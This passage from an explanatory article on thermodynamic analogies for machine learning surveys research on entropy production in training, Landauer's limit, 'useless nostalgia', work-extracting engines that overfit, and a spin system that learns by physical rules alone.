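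The paper's first test of the analogy used an artificial loss with three weights and equal noise. The loss, the entropy and the length of the weight vector closely matched the theory. When the weight decay changed at a fixed learning rate, the entropy stayed constant, as the theory predicted for that loss. The free energy was lowest at or very near the expected settings.

For real networks the assumption of equal noise fails, so the energy is unknown and nobody can check directly whether free energy is at a minimum. The researchers could test only the length of the weights and a Maxwell relation. They trained a thin version of the ResNet-18 image classifier, with 43,692 weights, on CIFAR-10 for one million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The length followed the law except when both were large. The strength of the noise is constant in the theory, but it changed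 with the settings. At the strongest weight decay, the temperature even fell as the learning rate rose over part of its range.

Under the Maxwell relation, the slope of the entropy against log η minus its slope against log p equals (d − 1)/2. After smoothing, the two sides differed by at most about 3%.

However, the Maxwell relation holds without any thermodynamics. Doubling all the weights, multiplying the learning rate by four and dividing the weight decay by four leaves the network's predictions unchanged throughout training, because the gradient halves when the weights double and every step is therefore exactly twice as long. The entropy rises by (d − 1) log 2 because the sphere is twice as large. Written in terms of slopes, this is the Maxwell relation. It holds for noise of any shape and for distributions that aren't Gibbs distributions, so the 3% agreement mainly shows that the entropy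 estimates were consistent.

### Entropy production and irreversible training

Other researchers have dropped the assumption of equilibrium and measured how far training is from reversible. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* derives a speed limit. In Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature, free energy falls at a rate equal to the average squared speed of the weights, which the paper calls entropy production. Steady motion has the lowest average squared speed for a given distance and time, so moving a distribution of weights a distance W in time t produces at least W²/t of entropy, whatever the training algorithm. Moving it 10 units produces at least 100 units of entropy if the move takes one unit of time, and at least 10 if it takes ten.

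The limit also applies if the learning rate changes. One conjecture in the paper is that wasteful training will appear as instability or poor reproducibility.

In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that four measures of irreversibility agree when the learning rate is small. All four give a quarter of the learning rate times the squared length of the update direction, which for gradient descent is the gradient. One of the four is entropy production, which they calculated by adding a little artificial noise and then letting it shrink to zero.

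For a single weight w with loss ½kw² and a learning rate η such that ηk = 0.1, one step of gradient descent takes the weight from w to 0.9w. A step back up the slope at the same learning rate takes it to 0.99w instead of w, so the process doesn't quite reverse. Gradient descent also shrinks the weight at a rate of 0.1054 per step, slightly faster than the rate of 0.1 for continuous motion down the same slope. Adding η/4 times the squared gradient to the loss raises the continuous rate to 0.105, which explains nearly all of the difference.

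Training therefore behaves as if it minimised the loss plus this quantity, which favours regions where the updates are small. For SGD the quantity is an average over examples, so it includes how much their gradients differ, and training tends to move towards regions with less noise.

One reason not to treat the learning rate as a temperature is that raising it strengthens both the noise and the preference for regions where the noise is weak. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols replaced at random. They then raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold and continued training. A higher learning rate made the transformer's updates fluctuate less, whereas in a simple linear model it made them fluctuate more, as a higher temperature would.

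## Is any physical work or heat involved?

In Alemi and Fischer's framework, temperature is only a multiplier and no heat flows. They contrast this with older research that treats a learning system as a physical object in contact with a heat bath at a real temperature. In that research, processing information takes energy, measured in joules.

### Landauer's limit and a real training run

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of memory, for example by resetting it to zero, releases at least k_B T log 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *Dissipative Learning* (Caraffa, 2026) gives this limit as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, so erasing one nat releases at least k_B T, or 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a billion bits of learned information from a model would therefore release at least 2.87 × 10⁻¹² joules.

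Real training uses far more energy than the limit. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) gives a figure on the order of 0.1 joules per token for a language model with 671 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The total is about 1.5 × 10¹² joules, more than 10²³ times the limit for a billion bits.

Most of that energy depends on the machine. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a digital computer uses about 5 × 10¹² k_B T to recognise one handwritten digit with a neural network. A proposed physical computer, trained to mimic the network, would need about 10⁵ k_B T.

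Even the theoretical minimum is no guide to overfitting. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, studied a computer that fits a straight line through the origin. It loads n data points, keeps only the fitted slope and erases everything else. With entropies H in bits, the minimum heat is

$$k_BT\log 2\,\bigl(n\,H(\text{point})-H(\text{slope})\bigr).$$

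The computer doesn't erase the information that the model keeps, which lowers the minimum heat. Suppose each data point holds 50 bits and the slope holds 20. The computer must then erase a net 4,980 bits for 100 points and 499,980 for 10,000. The larger dataset therefore raises the minimum heat, but it also reduces overfitting. If the noise in the data has variance 1, the generalisation gap in squared error falls from 0.02 to 0.0002.

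A training run's electricity use gives no information about overfitting. Training a network on random labels takes about as much electricity as training it for the same number of steps on real ones. Caraffa argues that regularisation (methods such as weight decay that limit overfitting) works by erasing information, and so must use energy. But by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a billion bits is only 3 × 10⁻¹² joules, which is too little to notice in any real run.

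### Memory that does not help prediction

A physical system that responds to a changing signal retains some memory of the signal's past. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) showed that the part of this memory unrelated to the signal's future wastes energy.

Let s be the state of the system and x_t the signal at time t. The system's memory is the mutual information between s and the current signal x_t, and its predictive power is the mutual information between s and the next value, x_{t+1}. When the signal jumps to the next value, it does work on the system by changing the energy of its current state. Some of this work raises the system's free energy, and the rest is lost. The energy terms cancel, and the lost work is

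$$\frac{W_{\text{lost}}}{k_BT}=H(s\mid x_{t+1})-H(s\mid x_t)=\text{memory}-\text{predictive power}.$$

Still and colleagues call this difference "useless nostalgia".

Suppose the signal is either high or low and keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step. A system that records the current value almost perfectly has 0.693 nats of memory, of which 0.368 are predictive. It loses 0.325 k_B T at each step, or 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If the signal were a fresh coin flip each time, none of the memory would be predictive, and the loss would be 0.693 k_B T, the same as Landauer's limit for one bit.

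The system can lose more energy while it settles after each jump, so the total loss is at least the sum of the nostalgia over all steps. Quenneville and Sivak (2018) report in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* that nostalgia accounts for the whole loss in simple models when the signal changes very slowly. Still and colleagues also strengthened Landauer's principle, so that the heat released must cover the erased information plus the nostalgia.

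The result assumes that the system starts in equilibrium with its heat bath and does not influence the signal. Nostalgia resembles overfitting because both involve information about the past that doesn't help predict the future. But this system has no training set, and its memory is information about the latest signal value. A system that remembers nothing has no nostalgia, just as an untrained model does not overfit.

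### How much can a neuron learn for a given amount of heat?

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a single artificial neuron whose weights jitter in a heat bath. The neuron has to learn a fixed list of inputs with random labels, so it can only memorise. The researchers proved that

$$\sum_{\text{examples}} I(\text{true label};\text{predicted label})\;\le\;\sum_{\text{weights}}\bigl(\Delta H+Q\bigr),$$

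where ΔH is the rise in a weight's entropy during training and Q is the heat it releases, in units of k_B T. The right side is the total entropy production of the weights. The bound holds for any learning rule without feedback.

A small entropy production, like a small relative entropy, limits how much a model can have memorised, but a large one does not necessarily mean that the model has memorised much. In the simplest case, a neuron has one weight and trains on one example, and a force pushes the weight towards +4 or −4, depending on the label. The trained neuron holds about 0.57 nats of information about the label whether the force switches on suddenly or builds up over 100 times the weight's natural settling time. Entropy production, however, is 8.7 nats in the first case and only 0.85 nats in the second.

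Goldt and Seifert's second paper, *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017), replaces the random labels with a rule set by a "teacher" network, and the neuron now has to label inputs it has never seen. The paper proves that, for a single weight and for very large numbers of weights, the information the neuron's predictions give about the true labels is at most the entropy production per weight. If the neuron is wrong on 10% of new inputs, its predictions give 0.368 nats of information per label, so each weight must have produced at least that much entropy. Entropy production therefore limits both memorising and generalising, and its size alone can't show which took place.

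### An engine that overfits

The closest physical counterpart to overfitting is in an imaginary engine that runs on data. The engine in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2024) randomises a tape of physical bits one at a time. Each bit could be a particle in either the left or right half of a box. A bit with a predictable value has low entropy, so as the engine randomises it, heat flows in from the surroundings and the engine can turn this heat into work.

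How much work it gets depends on its predictions. To extract work efficiently, the engine must first set the energy of each value to −k_B T times the logarithm of the probability it expects. It then slowly makes the two energies equal again. If the model θ inside the engine gives probability θ(y) to the value y that arrives, the work is k_B T(log 2 + log θ(y)). Over a string of L bits, this adds up to

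$$\frac{W}{k_BT}=L\log 2+\log\Pr(\text{string}\mid\theta).$$

The first term is the same for every model, so the engine that extracts the most work from a string is the one whose model gives the string the highest likelihood. Maximising work is therefore the same as ordinary training with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The generalisation gap, in units of k_B T, is the work per bit on training data minus the average work per bit on new data.

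Suppose a source emits bits independently, each with a 0.9 probability of being 1, and the training string happens to be ten 1s, which has a 35% chance. The table gives the work per bit, in units of k_B T.

| Probability that the engine gives to 1 | Work on the training string | Average work on new bits | Work lost to the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 (the truth) | 0.588 | 0.368 | 0 |
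| 0.99 | 0.683 | 0.224 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.693 | −∞ | ∞ |

The engine that does best in training assigns probability 1 to every bit being 1. This requires giving a 0 infinite energy, so processing the first 0 in the new data takes infinite work. Boyd and colleagues call this thermodynamic overfitting.

The last column is k_B T times the relative entropy of the true distribution to the engine's. Lloyd (2025, *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*) derives the same loss for organisms that live on energy from their environment. If they reproduce in proportion to the work they extract, natural selection updates the population's implicit predictions by Bayes' rule. The relative entropy in the table compares distributions over data, while the relative entropy between posterior and prior compares distributions over weights.

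#### More memory, more overfitting

Memory lets an engine extract more work when the bits depend on one another. In one of the paper's examples, 0s always come in runs of even length. An engine with two memory states can track whether it is in the middle of a pair of 0s, in which case the next bit must be 0. It extracts 0.231 k_B T per bit, compared with 0.057 k_B T for an engine that uses only how often each value occurs.

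Boyd and colleagues trained engines with one, two and three memory states on strings of up to 100 bits from a source with five states. For each wiring of the memory, the best predictions are the frequencies with which 0s and 1s arrived while the engine was in each state. They tried every possible wiring and kept the one that gave the most work.

Engines with more memory always did at least as well in training. On strings shorter than about 20 bits, many reached the maximum of k_B T log 2 per bit, because their model reproduced the training string with certainty. When trained on strings of up to about 50 bits, the three-state engine lost infinite work on new data. With so few bits spread over three states, some state had never received one of the two bit values, so the engine gave that value a probability of zero. With about 100 training bits, the three-state engine came close to the best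 possible work rate.

#### Two costs that reduce overfitting

The first remedy penalizes the engine for setting up its predictions. The penalty for each probability θ is −α log θ, which is very large when θ is near zero. The best predictions are then the observed frequencies after adding α to every count. With α = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which also follows from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. After ten 1s, the engine gives 1 a probability of 11/12 instead of 1. Its work on the training string, before subtracting the penalty, falls from 0.693 to 0.606 k_B T per bit, but its work on new bits is 0.366 k_B T per bit, almost the maximum.

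The other remedy starts the engine in a random memory state, so it must first synchronise with the pattern. An engine whose states make very different predictions loses a lot of work while synchronising. Boyd and colleagues call this loss the cost of autocorrection. It favours engines whose states differ only where the data strongly support a difference.

They tested the remedies on 200 random strings of 50 bits with three-state engines. The engines did best in training and worst on new data without either cost, and the reverse was true with both. Combining the costs also made extra memory an advantage at every length they tried, from 4 to 128 bits. But for the source with even runs of 0s, which needs only two states, a third state still lowered the work on new data. They averaged the exponential of the work, because a single infinite loss would have made an ordinary average meaningless.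 These averages therefore understate how bad the worst engines were.

The analysis makes strong assumptions. The engine works infinitely slowly and wastes no energy when its predictions are right. Its memory has only as many states as its model needs, and the search covers every possible wiring, which is feasible only for very small memories. Boyd and colleagues also note that physical systems don't generally maximise the work they extract.

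The remedies are only partly physical. The energy used in autocorrection follows from starting in a random state, but the set-up penalty is a proposal, and the researchers choose its strength α. Physics therefore suggests a form for the penalty but doesn't determine its strength. The same is true of the weight on relative entropy in a model's free energy.

### Weights as a heat reservoir

*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning Parametric Probabilistic Models* (Parsi, 2023) applies the thermodynamics of information to models that generate data, such as language models. It treats the model's output as the physical system and the model's weights as a heat reservoir that stores what the model learns.

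Parsi distinguishes memorised information, which is the information the weights contain about the training data, from learned information, which is the information the model's outputs contain about the same data. The outputs depend on the data only through the weights, so learned information can't exceed memorised information. Parsi treats the excess of memorised over learned information as a sign of overfitting.

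The copied lamp table shows a weakness in this measure. If the output is the full list of ten colours, the weights and the output each contain 6.93 nats of information about the training data, so the excess is zero even though the table only memorises the data.

### A spin system trained by physical rules alone

In September 2026, Corberi, dello Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic learning*, proposed a system that learns without any training algorithm. It consists of spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. Couplings between pairs of spins, each either +1 or −1, play the role of weights. Training relies on a large difference in speed:

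1. External fields force the input spins into a pattern and the output spins into its label.
2. The remaining spins settle almost at once into the arrangement with the lowest energy.
3. The fields switch to another pattern, and they do so many times before the couplings change noticeably. The couplings therefore drift towards values that suit all the patterns together.
4. After training, the researchers freeze the couplings, release the output spins and apply an input pattern to see which output appears.

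The largest networks the researchers simulated had 16 input spins, one hidden spin, 16 output spins and 288 couplings. Each pattern's label was the pattern itself, and any two patterns differed in exactly half of their spins. Every network memorised all the patterns it was given, meaning that its average output matched the right label better than any other. The match was weaker with more patterns and stronger in larger networks.

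To test generalisation, Corberi and colleagues flipped a quarter or an eighth of the spins in each training pattern. The networks still recognised many of the altered patterns, especially with an eighth flipped, and larger networks recognised more. This tests tolerance to damage but doesn't measure a generalisation gap, because the patterns are altered copies of the training data, not new examples from the same source.

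Corberi and colleagues kept the couplings and spins at temperatures close to zero because they expect thermal fluctuations to harm learning. Relative entropy has no weight in a model's free energy in the zero-temperature limit, so nothing in the set-up discourages memorising. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers leave aside the practical difficulties of doing so.
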